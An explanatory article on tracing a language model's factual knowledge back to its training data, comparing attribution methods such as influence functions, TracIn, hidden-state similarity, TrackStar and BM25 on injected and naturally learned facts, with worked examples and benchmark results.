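# Injected fictional facts and naturally acquired knowledge in tests of training-data attribution

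## What fact tracing is and why researchers inject facts

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on billions of words. It can then correctly complete many sentences about people, places and events, although nobody entered those facts individually. Fact tracing is the task of finding the training documents that led a model to state a particular fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) named the task in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They used it to test training-data attribution methods, which score training examples by how much they influenced a given model output. A method that passed the test would help people find where a model picked up a falsehood. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, also mention copyright protection and the fair division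 of credit among data sources as uses.

For most facts, though, nobody knows which documents a tracing method should find. Researchers therefore often add their own facts to the training data, so that they know the source of each. These are called injected facts, while natural facts are those a model learns from ordinary training text. Whether methods that work on injected facts also work on natural ones depends on how similar the two are.

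### How a model comes to know a fact

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model reads text in small pieces called tokens and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. After each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each of the model's adjustable parameters changes. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, attributes most of a model's knowledge to pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a pretrained model with a much smaller training set, often by orders of magnitude according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and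 Posttraining Distributions* (2025). A laboratory that cannot afford pretraining can therefore still afford tracing experiments on fine-tuned models.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's parameters at one moment of training. Each training stage starts from the last checkpoint of the previous stage. Some developers also publish checkpoints from the middle of pretraining, which lets outsiders follow a model's progress. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares about 20 checkpoints for each of several open models, all from the first trillion tokens of training.

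Researchers use several criteria to judge from a model's outputs whether it "knows" a fact. The most fine-grained measure is the log probability of the correct answer. For the prompt "Marie Curie's birthplace is the city of", this is log p(Warsaw | prompt). If training raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.05, its natural logarithm rises from about −6.9 to −3.0, so researchers can detect learning even though the model may still name another city. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) uses this measure for that reason.

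A stricter criterion requires the correct answer to rank first among the model's candidate outputs. Akyürek and colleagues asked whether a model that assigns an assertion 10% probability knows it. They decided to count a fact as learned in fine-tuning if the answer was missing from the model's top three candidates beforehand and ranked first afterwards. This rule is workable, but it treats a fact whose answer ranked fourth before fine-tuning as unknown, even though the model may have mostly learned it in pretraining.

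Neither criterion rules out that the model has memorized one sentence, so researchers ask the question in new words. Yu and colleagues phrase every test query in a format they kept out of the training documents. The score still depends on the grading method. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, tested small open models on questions whose answers occur in the pretraining text. One model with 1.9 billion parameters scored 11.4% on a set of reading-comprehension questions when the expected answer had to appear word for word in its output, and 17.3% when a second language model judged the answers.

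### Stating a fact and causing an answer

A request to trace a fact can mean two things. It can be a request for supporting documents, that is, training documents that state or imply the fact. Or it can be a request for documents with causal influence on the answer. Causal influence is the change in a model's output that would follow if a document had been left out of training. With θ for the parameters after normal training, θ₋z for the parameters after training without document z, and L(q, θ) for the loss on the query q with its answer, the causal influence of z on that loss is

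$$L(q,\theta_{-z}) - L(q,\theta).$$

A document can support a fact without having much causal influence on whether the model learns it. Yu and colleagues point out that dozens of differently worded articles may state Marie Curie's birthplace. Suppose there are forty such supporting documents. If a developer deletes any one of them and trains the model again, the other thirty-nine remain, the model very probably still answers "Warsaw", and the deleted article's causal influence comes out close to zero. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) made this objection to measuring influence by deletion in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, noting that removing one copy of an example probably has no effect, although the copies together matter. Deleting the whole group would be a fairer test, but the whole group may be hard to find because some documents may only imply the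 fact. In Akyürek and colleagues' example, a text that says Barack Obama was born in Honolulu implies that he was born in Hawaii.

A passage can also make "Warsaw" a likelier completion without mentioning Curie, for instance by describing other Polish scientists from Warsaw. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) reports many such cases among the scored pretraining passages of a model with 8 billion parameters. The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the passage with the highest score was about an American professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, from which "Dutch" is a good guess.

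These passages scored high on an estimate of influence, but nobody retrained the model to confirm the scores. Chang and colleagues instead ran a check that needs less computation. Starting from the finished model, they took a single training step on one passage and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Sentences that state the fact raised it by 0.52% on average, against 0.90% for the passages that their own method had picked. This is decent evidence that whether a passage states a fact and how much it changes the model's answer are different properties. It is weaker evidence about which passages originally taught the model the fact, because adding a document at the end of training differs from leaving it out at the beginning.

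Papers on fact tracing use terms inconsistently. Chang and colleagues reserve "attribution" for finding documents that state a fact and "influence" for finding documents that affect the model, while most other papers use "attribution" for both. "Proponent" sometimes means a document that truly supports the fact and sometimes a document that a method scores highly.

### Three families of attribution method

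Leaving out each document in turn and retraining would measure causal influence directly, but it would require one training run per document. Attribution methods try to avoid this by using a single trained model. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, sort them by the information they use: gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate text model, or shared words. The standard shared-word method is BM25, a text-search score that gives more weight to rarer words and does not use the language model. Research on fact tracing repeatedly uses two gradient methods and one based on internal states.

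Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. Their derivation gives document z a little extra weight ε in the training loss and works out how fast the best parameters move as ε grows. Close to the minimum they approximate the loss by a quadratic function, and the rate comes out as −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ). Here ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the document, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Leaving z out of a training set of n documents is the same as setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying by the gradient for the query then gives an estimate of the causal influence without any retraining:

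$$L(q,\theta_{-z}) - L(q,\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta).$$

A positive value means that the loss on the query would go up without the document, so the document helped. Koh and Liang's score measures the effect of adding weight to a document, so it has the opposite sign. Others, such as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), flip the sign so that removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence.

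A toy model with two parameters shows what the inverse Hessian contributes. Let the query gradient be (2, 1), and let documents A and B have gradients (1, 1) and (0, 2). Without the Hessian, the products are 2·1 + 1·1 = 3 for A and 2·0 + 1·2 = 2 for B, so A ranks higher. Now suppose the training loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, so that H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The inverse divides the first term by 4, which lowers A to 1.5 and leaves B at 2, so B now ranks higher. Where curvature is sharp, moving a parameter quickly raises the loss on the rest of the training data, so a single document can do little to shift it. Koh and Liang describe this as the resistance of the other training points.

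The derivation assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of a strictly convex loss. Language models do not meet this condition, and their Hessians are far too large to compute in full. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of real retraining. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, were much more pessimistic about fine-tuned language models. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and fine-tuning that had not converged. They also raised a more basic doubt, that a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. Their tests did not measure influence directly, but assumed that a training example was influential if it belonged to the same category as the query.

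TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, divides up credit for what happened during training and involves no removal. Imagine that the training program handles one document at a time. Whenever it uses document z, the loss on the query falls or rises by some amount, and the ideal TracIn score of z is the sum of those falls. Added up over all documents, the ideal scores equal the total fall in the query's loss from the start of training to the end. Each step changes the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the step size, so for small steps the fall is approximately η times the product of the two gradients. Replaying every step is impractical. The usable version therefore sums over k saved checkpoints θ₁ to θₖ:

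$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot \nabla L(q,\theta_i).$$

Pruthi and colleagues call documents with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that earlier definitions all change the training set, whereas TracIn holds it fixed and follows the parameters over time. Deleting the forty Curie articles one at a time gives each almost no influence, while ideal TracIn divides the credit among them, with more for those the model trained on before it had learned the fact. Many later studies drop the step sizes and divide each gradient by its norm, because long or unusual documents with large gradients otherwise dominate the top of the ranking.

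Methods based on internal representations use no gradients at all. As a network processes a text, each layer produces a vector for every token, called a hidden state. A common choice is to take the final layer's vector for the last token, h(z) for the document and h(q) for the query, and to compare their directions:

$$\text{sim}(z,q) = \frac{h(z)\cdot h(q)}{\lVert h(z)\rVert\,\lVert h(q)\rVert}.$$

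The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It takes little compute, but the formula doesn't use any information about training, so a document the model never saw can score as high as one it did. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this kind of retrieval into a model and explicitly does not claim that it shows training influence. Similarity scoring did very well in Li, Zhao and colleagues' category tests but poorly in Yu and colleagues' tests with invented facts. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and found low agreement between families of methods, though the level of agreement varied with the task.

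### Scoring a ranking

Whatever its formula, an attribution method ends with a ranking of training documents for each query, and researchers compare that ranking with a list of known supporting documents. Suppose that a small training set holds exactly three documents that support Curie's birthplace, and that a method returns this ranking:

| Rank | Document | Supports the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | News item about a hospital named after Curie | No |
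| 2 | Short biography of Curie | Yes |
| 3 | Travel guide to Warsaw with a list of famous natives | Yes |
| 4 | Biography of her husband | No |
| 5 | School reader on the history of chemistry | Yes |

Recall@N is the share of a query's supporting documents that appear among the method's top N results. If a fact has three supporting documents, two ranked in the top three and the third in the top five, Recall@3 is 2/3 and Recall@5 is 1. A fact with fifty supporting documents can never score above 20% on Recall@10. Yu and colleagues avoid that ceiling by setting N to the number of supporting documents. Chang and colleagues use the same name for a more lenient measure, the share of facts with at least one supporting document in the top ten, so figures from the two papers are not comparable.

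Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average over queries of one divided by the rank of the first supporting document. The ranking above contributes 1/2. If two other queries have their first supporting documents at ranks 1 and 5, the MRR over the three is (1/2 + 1 + 1/5)/3, or about 0.57. MRR ignores everything after the first supporting document, so a method that ranks one of forty supporting documents first and misses the rest can have a perfect score. Both measures depend on how many documents compete for the top places. Both also reward finding documents that state the fact, so a method would score lower if it correctly put a passage that influenced the model without stating the fact at the top.

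### Why researchers write the facts themselves

Calculating either score requires knowing which documents support the fact. For natural facts, these are hard to identify even when the whole training corpus is public. Gu and colleagues searched a corpus of 97 million web documents. For each question, they retrieved 100 candidates with BM25, kept those that contained the answer string, and had a language model read the 256 words on either side of the match to decide whether the passage answered the question. The last step was necessary because many matches are coincidental. For a question about which team won a women's basketball title, the answer "South Carolina" turned up in a passage about a different team's loss to South Carolina. Of 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, 73.9% had a match among the candidates, and 66.2% still had a supporting document after the check.

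Lists made this way are biased because a document that states the fact in unusual words may never reach the first 100 results. This gives BM25 an advantage if the list is then used to compare attribution methods. The list also doesn't show which documents causally influenced the model. Measuring that would require retraining, and Chang and colleagues remark that pretraining a large model is expensive to do even once.

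Injecting facts lets researchers know which training examples taught a model a fact without searching for them. Akyürek and colleagues describe a method they call novel fact injection. Researchers first find or invent facts that the pretrained model does not know. They then write training examples that state these facts and record which example states which fact. Finally, they fine-tune the model on these examples until it gives the right answers. Since the model could not give these answers before, it must have learned them from the new examples, so researchers can use the record to check whether an attribution method finds the right ones.

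The answer key is reliable only if the model had no other source for the injected fact. In that case, removing all the injected documents should remove the knowledge, apart from lucky guesses, so the documents that support the fact are, as a group, the ones that caused the model to know it. But the key doesn't show how much any one of fifty injected documents contributed. It also doesn't rule out influence from the rest of the fine-tuning set, which may, for example, have taught the model the form in which to answer.

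### What researchers inject

Fictional facts are about invented people, places or things and contradict nothing the model has learned. They range from bare to lifelike. Akyürek and colleagues generated 5,000 entities with names such as "entity-4", each with several spellings, and linked them at random through relations taken from real data. Yu and colleagues taught a model new functions that always return the same value, along with made-up rules for sending objects to one queue or another. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* inserts passages about invented but realistic entities during pretraining. Continued pretraining, in which an existing model is trained on additional plain text, is an intermediate approach. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, used it to train their models on a corpus called FakeWiki before collecting answers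 to trace.

Researchers can also inject real facts that the model does not know. Akyürek and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia abstracts in which earlier researchers had marked the facts. For their main comparison, they kept the facts that met the before-and-after rule described above. These sentences are ordinary text, but the model had seen all of Wikipedia in pretraining, so its ignorance of the facts was a matter of degree.

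Counterfactual facts are false statements about real entities, so they may contradict what the model already knows. A common source is CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) describes each record as having a real subject, a prompt, the true answer and a false one. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the true answer is Virginia and the false one is Milan. A training document that puts the road in Milan has to override the model's existing answer, while a document about an invented road would not.

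A canary is a unique string or record, such as an arbitrary sequence of digits after a fixed phrase, that researchers insert into training data to measure how much a model memorizes or leaks. Nothing else in the corpus can help the model guess it, so its source is as certain as possible. But random strings have no meaning, so they are the kind of material least like a naturally acquired fact, such as one about Marie Curie.

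### Where injected and natural facts may differ

Injected and natural facts may differ in how much exposure the model needs before the probability of the answer rises. A fact injected by fine-tuning appears in a small set of examples that the model may train on many times. The Curie articles are scattered among millions of documents on other subjects, some of which indirectly help the model learn the fact.

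Generalization is the ability to use a fact in a new wording or in an inference. For example, a model that has learned Curie's birthplace may also be able to answer a question about her native language. Akyürek and colleagues deliberately gave their numbered entities no connection to existing facts, which makes the source of the model's knowledge certain but leaves the model with little to infer.

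Forgetting is the loss of a fact as training moves on to other text. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* separates effectivity, the immediate gain in log probability when the model trains on an injected passage, from retainability, the fraction of that gain that remains after a given number of further steps. When a passage is injected once and then withheld, no repetition of the fact interrupts the forgetting, whereas a natural fact may keep appearing in new documents.

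The last question is whether a method that finds the source of an injected fact would also find the source of a natural one. Akyürek and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt this. A model may already predict a natural fact so well that further training on it produces almost no gradient, which is called saturation. The influence on that prediction may also be spread over so many similar documents that the signal from each is faint.

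## Real and invented facts under the same tracing methods

In the paper that named the task, Akyürek and colleagues also built two benchmarks, one from real facts and one from invented facts, and ran the same attribution methods on both. On the real facts, BM25 ranked supporting documents higher than any method that uses the model, but every one of those methods beat BM25 on the invented facts.

### How the two benchmarks work

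The benchmark of real facts, FTRACE-TREX, uses T-REx, a corpus of Wikipedia abstracts annotated with the facts each sentence expresses and where each fact's subject and object appear. For each fact in a sentence, Akyürek and colleagues made two training examples, one with the subject blanked out and one with the object, and the model learns to fill the blank. The roughly 1.56 million examples cover 552,381 facts. The 31,479 test queries come from LAMA, an older set of fill-in-the-blank statements about the same facts, with a fixed template for each relation. An example supports a query if its sentence is annotated with the same fact.

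For the query "Mishal Husain works for", whose answer is BBC, one supporting sentence reports that the BBC broadcast a series called Star Spell in 2005 and that Husain took over as its word pronouncer. A reader can infer that she worked for the BBC, but the sentence doesn't state this directly. The annotation is partly automatic, and Akyürek and colleagues warn that it may contain errors.

FTRACE-SYNTH has 50,000 invented facts that link 5,000 numbered entities through 37 relations taken from T-REx. Each entity has four spellings (entity-4, 4-entity, entity-IV and IV-entity), and each relation has two phrasings. Every training example states two unrelated facts, and the different combinations and blanks produce 3.19 million examples. The benchmark includes 10,000 queries about 5,000 of the facts.

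The spellings and phrasings vary so that a query shares fewer words with its supporting documents. In one training example, "CMXCVII-entity is the writing place of" precedes a blank whose answer is entity-MMMCCC. The matching query is "entity-3300 was written in", with the answer entity-CMXCVII. Both state that entity 3300 was written in entity 997. The study's BM25 program splits text at spaces, so it finds no words in common between the two. Some other supporting examples reuse the query's spellings, so BM25 can match them.

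The model is mT5-base, a multilingual text-to-text model with 580 million parameters. Before fine-tuning, its top three answers included the right one for 24.3% of the real queries. After 60,000 steps of fine-tuning on FTRACE-TREX, this share rose to 47.42%. The model's accuracy on the invented facts rose from 0 to 81%.

Akyürek and colleagues report their main results only for "finetune-learned" queries, those that the model learned to answer during fine-tuning, as judged by the before-and-after rule described earlier. This restriction is meant to keep saturated facts out of the comparison.

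Scoring every training example with a gradient method would have taken too long, so only a pool of examples was scored for each query. The pool contained all the supporting examples, the 100 examples that BM25 ranked highest, 100 random examples with the same answer as the query, and 100 random examples of any kind. Even so, gradient scoring took about 15 minutes of GPU time per query.

The pool contains every example BM25 would have ranked near the top of the full training set, so BM25's scores are exact. For the other methods, it leaves out more than a million examples that might have outranked the supporting ones, so their MRR on the full set could only be the same or lower. A model-based method that loses to BM25 on the pool would therefore also lose on the full set, but one that wins on the pool might not win on the full set.

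### The reversal in numbers

The study gives MRR and Recall@10 on a scale from 0 to 100. The "same-answer" baseline scores examples only by whether they have the same answer as the query. "Hidden states" compares internal representations, and the last two rows add its scores to TracIn's. The study used pretraining checkpoints only for the real facts.

| Method | Real facts, MRR | Real facts, Recall@10 | Invented facts, MRR | Invented facts, Recall@10 |
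|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-answer baseline | 14.50 | 10.32 | 36.47 | 2.45 |
| BM25 | 77.55 | 60.89 | 87.69 | 4.20 |
| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 48.56 | 56.02 | 100.00 | 8.02 |
| TracIn, pretraining checkpoints | 62.38 | 57.54 | – | – |
| Hidden states, fine-tuned model | 64.29 | 57.89 | 99.58 | 7.83 |
| Hidden states, pretrained model | 60.59 | 54.91 | – | – |
| Both, fine-tuned | 58.52 | 61.72 | 100.00 | 7.91 |
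| Both, pretrained | 67.66 | 61.59 | – | – |

On the real facts, the best model-based result was about ten points below BM25 in MRR, so BM25 was better at ranking a supporting sentence first. In Recall@10 the difference was under one point, which is smaller than the error ranges, so the two were about equally good at getting supporting sentences into the top ten.

Akyürek and colleagues also gave the model-based methods an advantage by trying many settings for them and reporting the best, while leaving BM25 at its defaults. For TracIn, they rescaled the gradients as the training program had and divided each by its length. Without that division, TracIn at the pretraining checkpoints lost almost 33 points of MRR. They also tested which layers of the network to use, and the best was the embedding layer, the first layer, which turns each token into a vector. They concluded that much of the hidden-state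 method's success comes from similarity of wording, which BM25 also measures.

Sample results show how the methods go wrong on real text. For the query "Kenneth Leighton plays", whose answer is "piano", BM25's top three results all came from a sentence about a prize-winning piano piece by the composer Kenneth Leighton. TracIn's top three matched only part of his name. They were about a school called Leighton Park, a priest named Kenneth Augustine Bray and a church on Leighton Road.

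### Why Recall@10 is low on the invented facts

TracIn has a perfect MRR on the invented facts but a Recall@10 of only 8.02%. Recall is low because many documents support the same fact, and the top ten results can't include them all. Queries in the study have 62 supporting documents on average, which would cap Recall@10 at 10/62, or about 16%.

Even that cap is too high to fit the scores. The study also reports Precision@10, the share of the top ten results that support the fact. TracIn's is 99.50%, so on average 9.95 of its top ten results were correct. If these make up 8.02% of all the supporting documents, there must be about 9.95/0.0802 ≈ 124 of them. The scores of BM25 and the hidden-state method imply the same number. This is twice the stated average of 62, possibly because each training example states two facts and the stated average counts only one of them. With 124 supporting documents,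 the cap is about 8.1%, which TracIn nearly reaches. BM25's 4.20% is about half the cap, which agrees with its Precision@10 of 52.02%.

Recall@10 can therefore rank the methods within the invented set, but its values there can't be compared with the figures around 60 on the real set. FTRACE-TREX has an average of 83 supporting examples per query, but this counts a sentence once for each different blank. The number of separate sentences must usually be much smaller, because the top ten results could include at most 12% of 83 separate sentences.

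### What differs between the two sets

The two benchmarks differ in at least nine ways, so comparing their results doesn't show that attribution methods work on invented facts and fail on real ones.

| | FTRACE-TREX | FTRACE-SYNTH |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Ordinary names of people, places and organisations | Numbered entities with four spellings each |
| Wording | Sentences from Wikipedia | Templates with two phrasings per relation |
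| Relations in the training set | 488 | 37 |
| Supporting examples per query | 83, including repeats of a sentence with another blank | 62 as stated, about 124 going by the scores |
| Links to other facts | Many, so the model can infer some answers | None, because the links are random |
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 24.3% (top three answers) | 0% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 47.42% | 81% |
| Labels | Partly automatic, with possible errors | Known exactly |
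| MRR of the same-answer baseline | 14.50 | 36.47 |

Akyürek and colleagues attribute the reversal to two of these differences. The model had prior knowledge of the real facts, which causes saturation, and real queries share more words with their supporting sentences, which helps BM25. The second explanation doesn't fit the MRR figures well. BM25 scored about ten points higher on the invented facts than on the real ones, although the design was meant to make word matching harder. BM25 fell behind because the model-based methods improved far more, with TracIn at the fine-tuning checkpoints gaining over 50 points.

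Saturation may account for part of that improvement, but the finetune-learned slice already excluded facts the model clearly knew. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining answers were "close to the surface" before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning therefore contributed little to them.

Redundancy probably accounts for another part, because it makes it easier to rank a supporting example first. If a query has 124 supporting examples and the pool holds at most 300 others, a random order would put a supporting example first at least 29% of the time. The same-answer baseline also scores much higher on the invented set. None of this produces a perfect MRR by itself, and TracIn's near-perfect precision in the top ten is a success on these facts. But the study did not vary one property at a time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

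A later result makes it even less likely that using invented facts alone determines which tracing methods work best. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on invented facts, but their results were the opposite of those on FTRACE-SYNTH. BM25 stayed strong, while most gradient methods, with their usual scoring, found at most about a third of the supporting documents. In one of their two tasks, every invented function has a unique name that appears in exactly the same form in the query and the training documents.

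Prior knowledge may also matter more for larger models than for mT5-base. In one test from *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, researchers fine-tuned several models on a mixture of true and false statements. After fine-tuning, models with 1 billion parameters gave more of both the true answers and the planted false ones. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave many more of the false answers but no more of the true ones, probably because it had learned most of the true facts in pretraining. The real facts that such a model learns only in fine-tuning would likely be few and mostly obscure.

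### Real facts learned in pretraining

The real facts in the main comparison were injected too, so FTRACE-TREX and FTRACE-SYNTH both measure how well a method traces facts learned in fine-tuning.

An appendix to the study comes closer to testing natural knowledge. Akyürek and colleagues looked at facts that mT5 got wrong at one point in pretraining and right later, without anyone having arranged for it to learn them. BM25 reached an MRR of 77.62, almost the same as before. The best model-based result was 65.91, again from adding the scores of TracIn and the hidden-state method. BM25 therefore led by about 12 points, compared with 10 for the facts learned in fine-tuning.

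That is weak evidence that the phase of learning makes little difference, and Akyürek and colleagues advise against a direct comparison. Facts learned in pretraining had on average 2.5 times as many supporting documents in the benchmark, presumably because the model learns frequently mentioned facts first. The answer key is also incomplete for these facts, because it lists sentences from T-REx, while the model may have learned them from other pages in its pretraining corpus that are not in the pool.

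In the appendix, TracIn scored lower with checkpoints from the phase in which the model learned the fact than with checkpoints from the other phase. This is unexpected because TracIn divides up credit for the fall in loss, so it should work best with checkpoints from the phase in which the fact was learned. For facts learned in fine-tuning, it scored 48.56 with fine-tuning checkpoints and 62.38 with pretraining checkpoints. For facts learned in pretraining, it scored 54.45 with pretraining checkpoints and 64.18 with fine-tuning checkpoints. One possible explanation is that on real text TracIn mostly measured some general similarity, such as shared names, and its scores had little to do with when the model learned the fact.

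### Tracing natural facts through a whole pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues studied facts that models had learned in ordinary pretraining, and they searched all of the training data. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on C4, a public corpus of English web pages with 365 million passages and about 160 billion tokens. Their 5,415 queries come from T-REx. To cover both rare and common facts, they counted the C4 passages that mention both entities in each fact and sampled up to 1,000 facts from each of six frequency bands, the lowest with 1 to 10 passages and the highest with 100,000 to 1 million.

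Their method, TrackStar, starts from the gradient of the loss on each passage and corrects it in several steps:

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(z,q) = \frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}.$$

V holds the typical squared size of each parameter's gradient, which the training program had already estimated. Dividing by its square root keeps a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating the score. P is a random projection that shrinks the billions of numbers in a gradient to 65,536 while roughly preserving the products between gradients. R is an average over products of the shortened gradients and is used in place of the Hessian. Chang and colleagues compute one version of R from the training passages and another from the test queries, and mix them. The query version reduces the weight of features all the queries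 share, such as the phrase "is located in the following country". The last step divides by the lengths of the two vectors. The stored gradients for C4 took up 87 terabytes.

The first test used the 19.6 million T-REx sentences as candidates, with about 2.5 labelled supporting sentences per fact. The second used all of C4, which has no such labels, so a separate language model judged whether a passage supports the fact. Its error rates were 11% to 13% in a manual check. MRR is on a scale from 0 to 1 here, and Recall@10 is the lenient version that Chang and colleagues use. Their tail-patch score is the result of the single-training-step check described earlier, averaged over the top ten passages. Gecko is a separate text-embedding model.

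| Candidates | Method | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% |
| T-REx sentences | Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31% |
| T-REx sentences | TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% |
| All of C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |
| All of C4 | Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% |
| All of C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |

BM25 was far better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but far worse at finding passages that influence the model. The pattern held when Chang and colleagues reworded the queries in two other ways. T-REx's labels favour BM25 a little, because they count some sentences as support just because both names appear. This can't explain the result on C4, where a language model judged the passages and BM25's lead was larger.

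The size of the candidate set had a large effect on scores. Chang and colleagues also tested TRAK, an earlier gradient method. Its MRR was 0.401 with about 300 distractors per query, as in the FTRACE pool, and 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences. Most of the drop came from details of TRAK that TrackStar handles differently, but it still shows that a good score on a small pool doesn't guarantee a good score on a large one. This also applies to TracIn's perfect score on FTRACE-SYNTH.

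The tail-patch score needs some caution because it gives gradient methods an advantage over BM25. As in TracIn, one training step on a passage changes the loss on the query by roughly the product of the passage and query gradients, and TrackStar ranks passages by a corrected form of this product at the same checkpoint. However, Chang and colleagues observe that some of TrackStar's corrections, which are meant to make its results more specific to the query, also raised the tail-patch score, although there was no theoretical reason to expect this. This suggests that the corrections remove noise.

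For facts with 100 to 1,000 mentions in C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten results supported the answer, and about another 40% matched at least part of one of the two names in the fact. The model learns a pattern from some of the influential passages that don't state the fact. For the query about what Disneyland is named after, the top result was a passage about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw. For the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top result was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Chang and colleagues suspect saturation here, since the model may have learned early in training that Munich is in Germany. A smaller number of results were irrelevant, such as the page about a comics podcast that came first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

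Partial matches were more common for rare facts, where the model may be guessing from associations between names and nationalities. Of the answers marked wrong for the 8-billion-parameter model, only 28.5% were supported by a retrieved passage, and many of these were correct alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais's occupation when the expected answer was "comedian". For most of the rest, the retrieved passages partly matched one of the names, which also suggests that the model was guessing from fragments.

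This kind of guess isn't possible in FTRACE-SYNTH, where nothing about entity 3300 follows from anything else. Chang and colleagues also found that TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and with more training, so the documents that best state a fact and those that most influence the model's prediction of it may overlap more in larger models. The overlap was still far from complete in their largest model, which had 8 billion parameters.

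### The missing comparison

Put on one scale, the results suggest that model-based methods do worse against BM25 as the test becomes more natural.

| Facts | Candidates per query | BM25, MRR | Best model-based method, MRR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, learned in fine-tuning (FTRACE-SYNTH) | A few hundred | 87.69 | 100.00 | +12 |
| Real, learned in fine-tuning (FTRACE-TREX) | A few hundred | 77.55 | 67.66 | −10 |
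| Real, learned in pretraining (FTRACE-TREX appendix) | A few hundred | 77.62 | 65.91 | −12 |
| Real, learned in pretraining (T-REx sentences) | 19.6 million | 59.2 | 36.5 | −23 |
| Real, learned in pretraining (all of C4) | 365 million | 68.7 | 33.8 | −35 |

The trend is suggestive at best, because the first three rows use a different model and different attribution methods from the last two, which also have far more candidates. The change of sign between the first and second rows is the clearest measurement of a gap between invented and real facts, and the model learned both sets of facts in fine-tuning.

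A controlled comparison would apply one attribution method to injected and natural facts in the same pretrained model, with the same candidates for both. A search of papers from June 2025 to October 2026 found no such study, though one may exist. The closest work found is by Yu and colleagues, who changed the loss that gradient methods use to compute scores. This change helped both on their invented facts and in a retraining test on the real facts in FTRACE-TREX. Their other improvement, scoring only a document's most influential tokens, helped greatly on the invented facts but made little difference on the real ones. However, they fine-tuned separate models for the two tests, and the FTRACE-TREX facts were also injected.

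Researchers could compare the two kinds of fact by adding documents about invented people to a corpus like C4 before pretraining, and choosing natural facts that occur equally often and in equally varied wording. They would then run TrackStar and BM25 on both groups, over all the passages. If TrackStar's MRR were much higher for the invented people, benchmarks built on injected facts would overstate how well the method traces natural knowledge.

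## One supporting document or many

The two FTRACE benchmarks differ, among other things, in how many training examples support each fact. That number affects tracing for both real and invented facts. A model trained without the only document that teaches a fact would not know it. When many documents teach the fact, as with the forty Curie articles, removing one hardly changes the model, so an attribution method has to detect many small effects. An injected fact can have one supporting document or many, because researchers choose how many to write, while a well-known natural fact almost always has many.

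### Why redundancy hides each document

The effect is easiest to see in log-odds. If a model gives the right answer probability p, the log-odds are s = ln(p/(1−p)), so s is 0 when p is one half. Suppose that without any supporting document the log-odds are −5, which is a probability of 0.007. One injected document then adds 8, which brings the log-odds to 3 and the probability to 0.95. Now suppose that eight natural documents teach a different fact and that each adds 1. The model ends at the same log-odds of 3 and the same probability of 0.95, but removing documents has very different results:

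| Documents removed | One injected document that adds 8 | Eight natural documents that add 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One | 0.007 | 0.88 |
| Four | – | 0.27 |
| All eight | – | 0.007 |

The natural document adds an eighth as much to the log-odds as the injected one, but removing it lowers the probability by only about a thirteenth as much (0.07 against 0.95). The difference is larger in probability because the curve that converts log-odds to probability flattens as the probability nears 1.

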